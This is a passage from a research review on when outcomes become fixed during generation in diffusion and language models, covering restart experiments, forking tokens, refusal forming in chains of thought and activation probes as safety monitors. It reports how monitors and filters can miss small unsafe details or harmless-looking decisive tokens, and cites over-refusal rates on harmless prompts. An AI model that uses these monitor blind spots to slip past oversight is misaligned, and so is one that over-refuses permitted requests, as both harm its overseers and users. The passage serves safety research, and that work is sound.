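These edits may have failed for reasons other than the feature already being fixed. Information can bypass the edited part of this network through other connections, which is why even the early edits had to be strong. The researchers also chose the style features at the middle step and matched them to features at other steps by the similarity of their labels, so the early and late versions may have been poor matches. In one failed edit, they tried to move a large book to the top left during the middle stretch. The book stayed where it was, but a teacup in that corner turned into a book, so an object's position can settle before its identity.

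Yu and Lu looked for signs of specific errors in FLUX.2-dev by generating 64 images for each of ten difficult prompts and comparing the activations behind correct and incorrect images at steps 3, 7, 14 and 21. Errors in spatial relations stood out most at step 3, and errors in counting at step 7. Wrong attributes, such as colour or material, were broadly detectable from step 7 onwards. These are differences between group averages, which may be too small to predict the result for a single image.

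### Switching the prompt partway

*SOWing Information* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) supplied the text prompt during only 100 of 1,000 denoising steps. The picture matched the prompt best when those 100 steps came early, and the prompt had almost no effect when they came late. The early steps must therefore have given the picture a subject that lasted through the later steps, most of which ran without a prompt.

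A late switch can still change who appears in the picture. In *Erase but Preserve*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Stable Diffusion v1.4 from drawing 80 copyrighted cartoon characters. For each character, they learned a stand-in with a similar outline but different details. Their system tracks the coarse structure of the running estimate and replaces the character with the stand-in once that structure begins to stabilise. In one example, this happened at step 720, counting down from 1,000, or progress 0.28.

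A vision-language model recognised the character in 66.9 percent of the images without a switch, 6.0 percent with the late switch, and 3.0 percent with a switch at the start. The late switch also kept more of the original picture, with a structural similarity of 0.467, compared with 0.319 for the switch at the start, where 1 is identical. So a character's identity is still highly steerable after the layout has begun to stabilise. It may still have been fixed by then in the sense used for restarts, because a restart keeps the original prompt.

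### What moves the moment

Some of the variation between models comes from the noise schedule, which determines when a run reaches a given noise level. If the layout in a flow model settles at σ = 0.9 and σ falls evenly from 1 to 0, the layout settles at progress 0.10. Some samplers spend more steps at high noise, using the rule σ = 3u/(1 + 2u), where u is 1 minus progress. With this rule, the same layout settles at progress 0.25. Yu and Lu measured the position of each bend as a share of the steps taken, so the gap between 0.11 and 0.21 may reflect different schedules as well as different models.

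The number of steps matters less, provided that they follow the same schedule, but it does limit how precisely anyone can intervene. If a bend comes 0.14 of the way through, a 50-step run has about seven steps to inspect before it, whereas in a four-step run that whole stretch falls inside the first step.

Stronger guidance should make features named in the prompt settle earlier, because it increases the prompt's influence from the first step. It does not consistently push features the prompt leaves open, such as which way a dog faces, toward one outcome. This is an inference from the guidance formula, not a measurement.

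In Duan and colleagues' experiment, the coarse part of the starting noise carried the image's composition. The starting noise matters most with deterministic samplers. With a random sampler, the layout should be settled sooner when the starting noise strongly favours one layout than when it is near the boundary between two.

The size of a feature strongly affects when it settles. Pei and colleagues placed partly noised pictures of faces, 128 or 256 pixels wide, in a 512-pixel field of noise for 100 steps and then finished them. The larger faces settled earlier, judging by how closely the finished pictures matched the originals. This agrees with the theoretical speciation time, which comes at a higher noise level for larger images. Size may also help explain why the class of a tiny CIFAR-10 picture settled as late as progress 0.35 to 0.50, although another possible reason is that the model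 had no prompt to follow.

The timing also differs between parts of one picture. In *Unlocking Diffusion Hierarchies*, Nakhli, Ramachandran and Ballan (2026) added varying amounts of noise to existing photographs and recorded which pixels Stable Diffusion treated as related. For a point on a truck's tyre, the related area at high noise included the truck and a nearby building. At lower noise it shrank to the truck and then to the wheels. These transitions came at different noise levels for different pixels, even in similar objects. Because the photographs already existed, the experiment measures what the network can distinguish at each noise level, not when the content of a new picture is settled.

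### Small unsafe details

An early check is therefore better suited to catching an unsafe scene than an unsafe detail, such as a small weapon or a hateful symbol on a sleeve. If two versions of a picture differ by a fixed amount at each affected pixel, the distance between them grows with the square root of the affected area. A change to 1 percent of the picture produces a tenth of the distance that a change to all of it would. By this rough calculation, the small detail could emerge when the ratio of noise to image is ten times lower than for the full change.

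When σ falls evenly, that ratio is 9 at progress 0.10 and 0.9 at progress 0.53. If a feature that fills the picture settles at 0.10, a detail with the same contrast that covers 1 percent of the picture would settle at about 0.53. This assumes that only the noise hides the detail and that the rest of the picture gives no clue to it. In practice, some details will be predictable earlier from their surroundings, as when a soldier's uniform makes a rifle more likely.

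CLIP similarity is a poor guide to when such details are settled because it compares the whole picture with the whole prompt. The curve can level off while a symbol on a sleeve is still unsettled. If the user asks for the symbol by name, a check of the prompt can catch the request before denoising begins. Details that the prompt does not mention are harder to catch.

### Whether early steps produce only outlines

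Some recent papers still say that outlines form in the early steps and meaning forms later. Li, Fu and colleagues write that models first build "low-level structure and outlines" and then turn to semantic details. Pei and colleagues say that meaning forms in the middle of the process. Skierś and colleagues, by contrast, analysed large models only at the highest noise level, because the models mostly use the prompt at the beginning of denoising.

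Much of the conflict comes from different uses of the word "semantic". Li, Fu and colleagues use it for the details that make a cartoon character recognisable, and in their example the change to "later" comes at progress 0.28, after all three bends in CAST. Yu and Lu measure whether the picture matches its prompt, which depends mainly on the objects and their arrangement. Tinaz and colleagues count artistic style among the high-level concepts, and style responds best in the middle of denoising. These descriptions can all be accurate, because a model can settle on a dog by a tree before it settles on which cartoon dog it is.

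The best stage to intervene also depends on the kind of intervention. Pei and colleagues recommend the middle stage for inserting a given photograph of a face. Inserting the face repeatedly between steps 700 and 500 produced a closer resemblance to the original than doing so earlier, between steps 900 and 700 (distances of 0.81 and 1.05 on a face-recognition measure). When they intervened with text, the effect was strongest at the start. Early steps can establish the coarse content that a sentence specifies, but the noise at that stage destroys the fine details of a photograph.

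The numbering of timesteps adds to the confusion. Nakhli and colleagues count upwards from the clean image, so their "earlier timesteps" come at the end of generation. They associate these with parts of objects and later timesteps with whole objects, which sounds like the reverse of the usual order only because of the numbering.

The claim about outlines is partly right, since an object's identity can change after its outline has settled. It is wrong if it means that early steps don't affect content. A safety system built on that assumption would ignore the steps that usually determine the image's subject.

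### Reproduced training images

In *Critical windows*, Li and Chen reason that a model concentrates more probability around the pictures it trained on, so those pictures should survive more added noise. They tested this on a CIFAR-10 model, using 1,000 pictures from its training data and 1,000 others. They added noise to each picture for 50 of 100 steps, denoised ten copies, and measured how far the copies were from the original.

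The distance identified training pictures with an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.88 and 0.91 for two existing methods. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it found only 23 of the 1,000 training pictures, though the other methods missed 11 of those. Being in the training set therefore makes only a small difference to how much noise a typical picture survives. Pictures that the model reproduces exactly are a more extreme case.

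An idealised calculation indicates when such a copy would settle. Suppose the model produces one memorised picture with probability w, and its other pictures vary independently in d directions with standard deviation 1. Let r be the ratio of noise to image in the current state. In a run heading for the memorised picture, the odds of ending there are typically

w/(1 − w) × (1 + 1/r²)^(d/2)

In this example, d = 1,000 and σ falls evenly over the schedule. The prompt triggers the copy in 1 in 100 runs, compared with 1 in a million without it. The table shows the chance that the run ends in the copy if the engineer keeps the prompt, and the chance if the engineer drops it at that point.

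| Progress | Prompt kept | Prompt dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 7% | under 0.01% |
| 0.09 | 57% | 0.01% |
| 0.12 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.14 | over 99.9% | 32% |
| 0.16 | over 99.9% | 98% |

In this example, the copy becomes predictable at about progress 0.09, and dropping the prompt still avoids it until about 0.12. By 0.16 the noisy state contains so much of the picture that the model completes it without the prompt. Weakening the guidance would be like partially removing the prompt and would have to happen at least as early. Real networks store pictures less exactly and the effective value of d is uncertain, so the step numbers are only illustrative. But there could be very little time to avoid a copy after detecting it. For a cartoon character the model has learned from many different pictures, a switch at progress 0.28 still worked in most cases.

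## Restarting text from partial outputs to find where the outcome changes

Restart experiments are simpler for text than for images. An autoregressive model computes each token from the text before it, so cutting off the end of an answer returns the model to a state it passed through while writing it. Li and colleagues point out that for these models, degrading a finished output and restarting from a stored state are equivalent. The method requires only a way to make the model continue a given text, not access to internal activations.

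### The procedure and its sampling error

A typical experiment has six steps:

1. Generate one complete answer, the base text.
2. Cut it at some point and discard everything after the cut.
3. Have the model finish the remaining text n times, with fresh random draws.
4. Classify each result, for example as a refusal or by its final answer.
5. Take the share of results with the outcome in question as the estimate of the outcome probability at that cut.
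6. Move the cut and repeat.

The estimates form a curve along the base text. A sharp change between two neighbouring cuts suggests that the words between them mattered, provided the change is not just noise in the estimates.

When the true probability is 0.5, an estimate has a standard error of 0.16 with 10 restarts and 0.05 with 100. A jump is the difference between two estimates, each with its own error, so its standard error is larger, at 0.22 with 10 restarts per estimate and 0.07 with 100.

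Suppose the true probability is 0.5 at every cut, so no part of the text changes it. With 10 restarts per cut, two neighbouring estimates would still differ by 0.5 or more about 4 percent of the time. An answer with 20 pairs of neighbouring cuts would show 0.8 false jumps of this size on average. With 100 restarts per cut, the chance of such a jump is less than one in a billion per pair.

False jumps also look different from real ones. They usually disappear at the next cut, where the researcher draws a new sample. After a real change, the outcome probability stays at the new level on average because it is a martingale.

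Some errors remain however many restarts are run. If a judge mislabels 5 percent of responses, a completely fixed outcome will appear to have a probability of 0.95 or 0.05. Cuts that are too far apart can also make a gradual change look like a critical window. If a probability rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 100 tokens, it rises by only 0.1 between cuts 10 tokens apart, but by 0.6 between cuts 60 tokens apart.

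### Jumps in answers to reasoning questions

Li and colleagues first tried the method on a case where the right result was obvious. Llama 3.1 8B filled in five blanks, choosing each time between two words such as "Pirate" and "Ninja". In 10,000 regenerations, the chance of getting the same answers again jumped at the tokens that identified each choice. This shows that restarts can trace a change to a single token, although here each choice was visible as soon as it was made.

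Their tests on MATH problems were part of a larger experiment with three models and 400 questions from each of seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge. After each completion they asked the model to state its final answer in a fixed format. They counted a rise of more than 0.5 between consecutive cuts as a critical window. With 100 restarts per cut, sampling error alone would almost never produce a rise that large.

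Answers with a window were less accurate than answers without one in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark.

| Model | MATH answers with a window | Accuracy gap on MATH | Accuracy gaps across all seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.2% | 41 points | 15 to 73 points |
| Phi-3 7B | 30.2% | 36 points | 21 to 50 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.6% | 46 points | 3 to 55 points |

Much of this correlation could come from how the curve is defined, so it does not show that windows cause errors. The curve tracks the chance of repeating the original answer, whether or not it was correct. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 80 percent of runs, only one wrong answer is possible, and a single step settles which answer appears. In a correct run, the chance of repeating the answer rises from 0.8 to 1 at that step, which is too small a rise to count as a window. In a wrong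 run, it rises from 0.2 to 1, which does count. Accuracy would then be 100 percent in runs without windows and 0 percent in runs with them, even though every run passes through the same decisive step.

Question difficulty could also explain the link between jumps and errors. A model's answers to a hard question vary more between runs, so the probability of repeating any one of them starts lower and has more room to jump. Models also make more errors on hard questions. To separate these explanations from a causal effect, researchers could compare answers that start with the same probability. They could also rewrite the text inside a window and check whether accuracy improves more than after a similar rewrite elsewhere.

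### Tokens at which the answer forks

The token-by-token version of the method came earlier. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for single tokens that would change the final answer if the model drew a different one. They took a greedy answer from GPT-3.5 and visited every position in it. At each position they tried up to ten possible next tokens, all with a probability of at least 5 percent, and completed the text 30 times after each one. A second model extracted the final answers. The distribution of answers at position t is then

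o_t = Σ p(w) × o_{t,w}

Here p(w) is the model's probability for token w, and o_{t,w} is the distribution of final answers after that token. The o_t values show how the distribution of final answers changes along the greedy text, and the o_{t,w} values show what it would have been if the model had sampled a different token at position t.

Taken literally, the published formula also weights each sampled completion by its probability. That would count probability twice, because likely completions are already sampled more often. The later *Forking Fast* weights completions equally in its error analysis.

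To find sharp changes, the 2024 study measured how far each o_t had moved from the distribution at the start. A statistical model then divided the curve of these distances into segments, each with its own level and slope. The researchers counted an answer as having a change point if, under the model, at least one change point was more than nine times as probable as none. This procedure can miss a change if the likely answer switches from A to B and both are equally far from the starting distribution, because the measured distance stays the same.

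The results varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Answers with at least one change point |
|---|---|
| Tracking a coin through a series of flips | 0% |
| Writing a story with one of two given endings | 7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 27% |
| Multiple-choice mathematics (AQuA) | 30% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | 43% |
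| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |

With about 30 answers per task, a share of 30 percent has a standard error of about 8 points, so the differences between the middle rows are not reliable. In HotpotQA and the two mathematics tasks, most change points fell in the middle of the answer. MMLU, AQuA and the last-letter task also had many change points near the end.

Some forks occur where a reader would expect them, at the token where the model makes an error. One HotpotQA question depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common answer among continuations until token 34, where the model named Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. Nearly all continuations from that point ended with the wrong actress. The researchers found that drawing "Robin" at that position instead led to a completely different distribution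 of answers.

Other forks occurred at seemingly harmless tokens. In a problem about electricity use, the distribution of final answers depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by". A safety check that looks only for alarming words would not flag a bracket, even if most of the change in outcome probability happened there.

Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance that a model would sample a full answer without drawing any token that greatly changes the distribution of answers. With two possible answers, their threshold corresponds to a change of about 0.42 in the probability of each. The average chance ranged from 0.13 for MMLU to 0.33 for AQuA. It was 0.20 for the coin task, even though none of the coin answers had a change point. Both coin results can be true because the probability of the greedy text's answer rises only slightly each time the text passes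 a position where such a token could have been drawn. Many small rises leave no sharp change in the curve, but a model that samples its text has many chances to draw such a token.

### Making restarts cheaper

Analysing one answer this way took about a million tokens, or about $2 with GPT-3.5. That rules out routine use on live traffic and limits how many answers a researcher can study. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues asked how many restarts the method needs. They collected 1.77 billion tokens on 100 multiple-choice questions by restarting Llama 3 8B's answers from every token and a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model's answers from every sentence.

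The differences between estimates from separate sets of n restarts shrank almost exactly in proportion to 1/√n, as expected if they were due only to chance. The true probability curves are nearly flat between forks, so restarts at neighbouring positions largely repeat the same measurement.

Their method uses this redundancy. It first searches for change points in the counts of final answers. Within each segment between change points, it then pools the counts from neighbouring positions, giving the nearest ones the most weight. With cuts four tokens apart, this smoothing made five restarts per cut as accurate as 25 unsmoothed ones, and 30 as accurate as about 100. At 100 restarts per cut, smoothing no longer helped.

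The savings are smallest near forks, where accuracy matters most. With 30 restarts per cut, the average error there rose from 0.07 with cuts four tokens apart to 0.09 at eight tokens and 0.16 at sixteen. Wider spacing made little further difference because the method had already missed the fork. At the largest forks, smoothing was slightly less accurate than using the raw data. One likely reason is that a change point placed a few tokens off makes the method pool counts from both sides of the jump. The method's 90 percent uncertainty ranges contained the reference value only 48 to 64 percent of the time on the questions used to develop it, so the researchers recommend using only the central estimates.

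Another way to save computation is to choose the restart points one at a time by binary search. Li and colleagues note that the developers of Microsoft's Phi-4 used this method to find decisive tokens, which they then used to build training examples. If the probability of the outcome differs between the start and end of a passage, restarts from the midpoint show which half contains more of the change. The search then repeats on that half, and nine halvings narrow 512 tokens to one. It can miss a rise in probability that a later fall cancels.

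### Where refusal forms in a chain of thought

Yamaguchi and colleagues used restarts to study refusal in four open reasoning models. Their 1,946 prompts were harmful or borderline requests from five benchmarks. For their first test they added 500 borderline prompts, because some models refused nearly everything in the original set. They generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers from each chain, then compared the spread of compliance scores across all 25 answers with the spread within each chain.

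| Model | Average compliance score | Average spread given the prompt | Average spread given the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The spread here is a standard deviation. Once GPT-OSS-20B has written its reasoning, the outcome is almost entirely settled. In the other three models, resampling only the final answer can still change the outcome.

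The averages overstate the effect of the chain, because the standard deviation of five answers tends to be smaller than that of 25. Suppose a model complies with a prompt in one answer out of ten, whatever chain it has written. The expected standard deviation is then about 0.28 over all 25 answers but 0.17 within groups of five. The chain has no influence in this example, yet the fall is 38 percent, the same as in Qwen3-8B. The 93 percent fall in GPT-OSS-20B is much too large to explain this way.

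Individual prompts provide stronger evidence. On some prompts, the answers generated from any one chain were either all refusals or all full compliance. If the chain had no influence and each answer were a coin toss, all five chains would give unanimous results about once in a million prompts. The chain therefore affects refusal on at least these prompts. The researchers note that getting the same result from every chain doesn't show that the chain has no influence, because a model may work out its refusal during the chain and still reach the same result every time.

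#### Restarts at each sentence

To locate the change, the researchers selected prompts whose scores had a spread of at least 0.43 given the prompt and at most 0.03 given the chain. If every score is 0 or 1 and all five chains are complete, a prompt passes only when the scores within each chain all agree and the chains split three to two. The selection therefore ensures that the outcome is undecided at the start of each run and fixed by the end, so only the path between those points is a finding.

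They drew 32 of these prompts for each of two models, cut the chains after every sentence, and restarted generation ten times from each cut. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the spread fell sharply near the beginning and stayed low. In many chains it collapsed after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B it fell gradually over the whole chain.

An average over chains can change gradually even when each chain jumps at a different sentence. The researchers also plotted individual chains for three prompts per model, and those from GPT-OSS-20B changed gradually too. But with ten restarts per cut, the standard error can reach 0.16, so these plots cannot rule out a moderate jump in any one chain.

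They then tested the first sentence directly by starting new chains with openings that the distilled Llama model had written and generating 15 completions for each. For one prompt, two openings with nearly the same meaning produced average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In the distilled Qwen model, the same two openings scored 1.00 and 0.13. Both models were trained on text written by DeepSeek-R1, so they may have learned the same associations between openings and outcomes.

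Training may also explain the contrast with GPT-OSS-20B. OpenAI trained that model to reason about safety policies within its chain of thought, whereas DeepSeek documents no safety-specific training for its distilled models. But the models differ in many other ways, so comparing two of them cannot establish whether training caused the contrast.

For these prompts, a filter applied only to the request cannot reliably predict the verdict, because the random sampling that decides it happens later. Predictions at the first token can still be good on ordinary prompts, since most of those have the same outcome in every run. In the distilled Llama model, a check after the first sentence of reasoning could often predict the verdict before the user saw any of the answer.

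### Later commitment in agents and arithmetic

Two studies of tasks other than refusal found that models commit much later. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through a small grid, collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model wrote a chain of thought before each move. The researchers stopped this text at many points and forced an immediate choice between left, right, up and down. They define commitment as the earliest point after which the preferred move never changes.

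Over 1,276 decisions, the median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning, and the preferred move changed an average of six times before that point. The probability of the eventual move rose gradually, from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. In the 753 decisions where the text announced a choice, the forced choice nearly always settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens.

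The model's choice could also still be steered. Okcu and colleagues appended a sentence claiming that the second most likely move was correct, then made the model choose immediately. They report results for 201 cases in which the suggested move differed from the one the model eventually made.

| Probability of the eventual move before the insertion | Cases that switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
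| below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or higher | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6 percent of cases, so the effect depended on what the sentence said. But the model had to choose immediately, and it might have rejected some of these suggestions if it had gone on reasoning.

The answer is settled latest in arithmetic. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied how three successive training versions of Olmo 3 7B add four- and six-digit numbers. He cut 231 worked solutions at natural boundaries, such as headings and single steps, and asked each version to give the final answer immediately. A solution counts as committed from the first boundary after which every immediate answer is correct.

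Between 0 and 18.8 percent of solutions were committed halfway through, depending on the number of digits, which version of the model wrote the solution and which version answered. The range was 0 to 44.4 percent when solutions were 80 percent complete, and 40.0 to 84.4 percent at the end. The final figures are below 100 percent partly because the sample includes solutions with wrong results, which the answering version usually repeats. In a separate test with ten wrong solutions, the earliest version repeated all ten results, while the fully trained version repeated seven and gave the correct sum for the other three.

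Among solutions with correct results, accuracy followed a U shape. The models could often give the right sum before any reasoning, but not after the first few steps, and then could again near the end. Dalton suggests that a half-finished solution makes the model more likely to give the intermediate results it has just written. For example, a model asked for the final sum straight after the tens column may give the result for that column.

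### Why the commitment points differ

The studies measure different things because a restart lets the model finish reasoning before it answers, while a forced answer shows what it would reply at that moment. Either result can settle first. Two invented runs illustrate this, one where the model adds two numbers and one where it chooses a move.

| Progress | Sum: restarts giving the final result | Sum: immediate answer | Move: restarts giving "left" | Move: immediate choice |
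|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | right | 0.55 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.96 | wrong | 0.60 | left |
| 0.50 | 0.97 | wrong | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.98 | wrong | 0.96 | left |
| 1 | 1.00 | right | 1.00 | left |

If "fixed" means a probability of at least 0.95, the commitment point measured by restarts is at the very beginning for the sum and at progress 0.75 for the move. Measured by immediate answers, it is at the end for the sum and at the beginning for the move.

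The arithmetic results probably resemble the first run. The fully trained Olmo version got 93.1 percent of additions right when it reasoned step by step, counting only problems where it finished its responses both with and without reasoning. Restarts from the prompt would therefore give the correct sum for most of those problems, so the outcome would look nearly fixed before the first step. The model still has to calculate the sum, so a fixed outcome does not mean the answer is already available.

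Li and colleagues compared the two measures on Llama 3.1 8B. An immediate answer matched the original answer less often than a restart did. The difference was largest on the two mathematics benchmarks and very small on the others. They suggest that the answer is harder to extract from the middle of a mathematical derivation. The choice of measure should therefore matter less for refusal, where even short reasoning can support a verdict. None of these studies tested that.

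The choice of prompts also affects the result. The refusal experiment excluded the many prompts whose outcome never varies, which puts their commitment point at progress 0. The grid study did not select decisions this way. The arithmetic study compared only problems for which all three versions produced a complete solution, which removed many of the longer additions.

When the commitment point is measured as a fraction of the output, it depends on how much the model writes after committing. If a model settles on a move after 500 tokens and writes 500 more, its commitment point is 0.5. If it had written only 50 more, the commitment point would be 0.91. A model that reasons at length after settling on an answer therefore appears to commit early. For a monitor that has to act in time, the number of tokens left before the answer or action is more useful than the fraction.

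GPT-OSS-20B was tested in both the refusal study and the grid study, and its outcome settled gradually in both. This suggests that how an outcome settles depends on the model as well as the task, but the studies measured it differently, one with restarts and the other with forced choices. Running both measures on the same unselected prompts would show how much of the spread in commitment points comes from the models.

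## Predicting the outcome from a model's internal activations

Restarts show when an outcome is fixed, but each one requires a new generation. A probe adds almost no computation, because the model computes its activations anyway. However, it gives weaker evidence, since an outcome can be predictable across many prompts while it is not yet fixed for some of them.

### Training and testing a probe

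An activation is the list of numbers that one layer of the network produces for one token. In the small model that *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines, each list has 2,048 numbers, and the model produces 29 such lists per token. To build a probe, a researcher runs the model on many prompts, saves the activation h at one chosen token and layer, lets the model finish, and labels each result, for example as a refusal or as compliance. Most probes then estimate the probability of a refusal as

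p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Training finds the weights w and the constant b that best fit the labels. The researcher then tests the probe on prompts left out of training, usually measuring AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen refusal a higher score than a randomly chosen compliant answer. Repeating this at successive tokens shows how predictable the outcome is as generation proceeds.

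A probe can memorise its training set, because each activation contains thousands of numbers and there are often only a few hundred examples. A common mistake is to split activations from one chain of thought between the training and test data, which hides the memorisation because those activations resemble each other. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) avoids this by keeping all the activations from a question on the same side of the split. Trying every layer and reporting the best test score also inflates the result. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to act or abstain, instead chooses the layer using only the training data.

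### Controls

A probe can score well on a test by detecting something other than the property it is meant to detect. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes separated three kinds of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy, but differences in task format explained the entire result.

One safeguard is a text-only baseline, a classifier trained on the words alone. In *Why2Speak*, probes were only modestly better than such a classifier when applied before the chain of thought, but much better when applied after it. Most of what the early probes detected was therefore already in the prompt, and the reasoning added information about the decision.

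Another check is to test probes on data from a different source. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes to recognise unsafe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark whose harmless prompts also contain alarming words. The probes scored 0.878 to 0.931, against 0.728 for the best text classifier. On OR-Bench, whose prompts other researchers wrote using a different method, the probes' scores fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, and the text classifier's to 0.640. At its default threshold, a probe would have blocked about a third of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The probes were trained to classify prompts, so these scores don't measure how well they predict the model's response.

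A probe that predicts refusal also needs separate scores for harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose a model refuses 80 percent of harmful prompts and 10 percent of harmless ones, with equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only whether a prompt is harmful would reach an AUROC of 0.85 on the combined set. Within either group it would score 0.5, because it can't separate the prompts the model will refuse from those it will answer.

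### Two meanings of "early exit"

Researchers use "early exit" to mean two things. The first involves a model's layers, which process each token in order. A researcher can read a provisional prediction from an early layer before the last layer runs, which saves part of the computation for that token. In the second, a researcher stops the chain of thought at an early step and makes the model answer, which saves generating the rest of the reasoning.

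A probe can be early in the model's layers or early in the sequence of tokens, but only the token position shows how far generation has progressed. For example, a probe on the last layer at the first token is late in the layers but early in generation. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read DeepSeek-R1's final answer only from the second half of its layers, but on easy questions they could do so near the start of its reasoning.

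### Reading refusal before the reasoning starts

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) is the most detailed study of refusal. It tested four open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model responded once to each of 2,500 harmful and 6,750 harmless prompts. Four safety classifiers judged the final responses, and a response counted as a refusal if at least three agreed.

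A probe on the last-layer activation of the first thinking token predicted whether the model would refuse or comply with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers, was 76 to 88 percent. Pooling harmful and harmless prompts raised the AUROC to 0.897–0.971, so the lower, unpooled range does not depend on telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

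For comparison, Ri and colleagues trained a classifier on the text of the first thinking token. On the pooled prompts, it scored 0.499 to 0.515 for three models and 0.601 for GPT-OSS-20B. This rules out the possibility that the first token's text reveals the outcome. The control is weak, though, because a single opening token carries little information whatever the prompt. A classifier trained on the full prompt text would have been a better comparison.

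That omission matters because refusal rates differ between the benchmarks. GPT-OSS-20B refused 58.1 percent of the harmless prompts from OR-Bench, 42.9 percent from FalseReject and 3.0 percent from CoCoNot. On these three sets, a probe that detected only which benchmark a prompt came from would score about 0.67. Detecting topic and style within each benchmark could raise the score further. The probes probably detect more than these cues, but the study does not show how much.

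#### Where the signal appears

Ri and colleagues also trained probes at 20 evenly spaced positions in the prompt. The signal was weak until near the end, where it rose sharply. Some rise is unavoidable, because an activation in the middle of a prompt contains no information about the words that follow. But the sharpness of the rise suggests that the model combines the relevant information in the last few positions before it starts to write.

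During the chain of thought, they measured how far apart the two outcomes were with the ratio

J = |μ_R − μ_C|² / V

Here μ_R and μ_C are the average activations for refusals and compliant answers, and V is the total variation within the two groups. J was high at the first token, fell in the middle of the reasoning and rose again at the end. Five other models showed the same pattern, including the larger Qwen3-32B and two distilled DeepSeek models.

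The dip probably occurs because the traces diverge. At the first token, nearly all of them are doing the same thing. Halfway through, one may be listing chemicals while another discusses the law. Because last-layer activations largely reflect the next word, this variation raises V and hides the difference between the averages. The dip does not mean that the outcome became less settled. Every later state includes all the earlier text, so an ideal predictor cannot become less accurate on average as the text grows.

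### Whether the reasoning changes the verdict

To test the effect of the reasoning itself, Ri and colleagues sampled eight chains of thought per prompt and cut each one after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of its length. The model then wrote eight final responses from each cut. If q is the share of refusals among those eight, the "continuation variance" is the average of 4q(1 − q). It is 0 when all eight responses agree and averages 0.875 when each response is equally likely to be a refusal or not.

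The continuation variance was below 0.2 in every model after 20 percent of the thinking, and it fell further after that. An average of 0.2 could arise if every cut had a refusal probability of about 0.06 or 0.94, or if 23 percent of the cuts had even odds of refusal and the rest were completely fixed.

Two features of the design limit the conclusion that the first fifth of the reasoning settles the verdict. The prompts were not selected for variable outcomes, so many were probably settled before any thinking, as in the experiments of Larsen and of Yamaguchi and colleagues. The model also had to answer immediately after each cut, so the eight responses could agree on refusal after 20 percent of the reasoning and on compliance after 100 percent, with variance near zero both times. Such changes do happen, since in most of the models the rate of compliance rose as the researchers allowed more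 of the reasoning.

#### Sentences that seem to deliberate

Chains of thought sometimes appear to change direction, for example from "this could be dangerous" to "but the user may have a good reason". Ri and colleagues had three large language models label each sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15 and 34 percent of traces contained at least one reversal. For each reversal, the researchers cut the trace before and after it and generated 100 final responses from both cuts.

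The outcome was already fixed before 72.8 to 76.6 percent of reversals, meaning that the refusal rate was at most 5 percent or at least 95 percent. Between 71 and 92 percent of reversals made no statistically significant difference, though the test could miss shifts of 0.1 in the refusal rate even with 100 responses per cut. Reversals that had a significant effect moved the verdict in the direction of the text 87 to 98 percent of the time. Visible deliberation therefore does sometimes affect the outcome in these models, but seldom.

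#### Turning the reasoning off

For each prompt, Ri and colleagues then compared 32 responses generated with thinking to 32 generated without it. The majority verdict stayed the same for 70 to 97 percent of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where it changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Thinking made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more compliant with both, and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse both.

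In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had found much larger effects in distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. They forced the models to skip thinking, to begin with a short thought stating that little thinking was needed, or to keep thinking well past their normal stopping point. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that received a safe response with greedy decoding.

| Model and benchmark | Normal thinking | None | Short | Extended |
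|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, StrongREJECT | 36.4% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 42.2% |
| R1-7B, WildJailbreak | 49.6% | 89.2% | 64.0% | 52.0% |
| R1-32B, StrongREJECT | 50.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 76.4% |
| R1-32B, WildJailbreak | 57.2% | 98.8% | 92.4% | 58.8% |
| R1-70B, StrongREJECT | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |
| R1-70B, WildJailbreak | 67.2% | 98.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |

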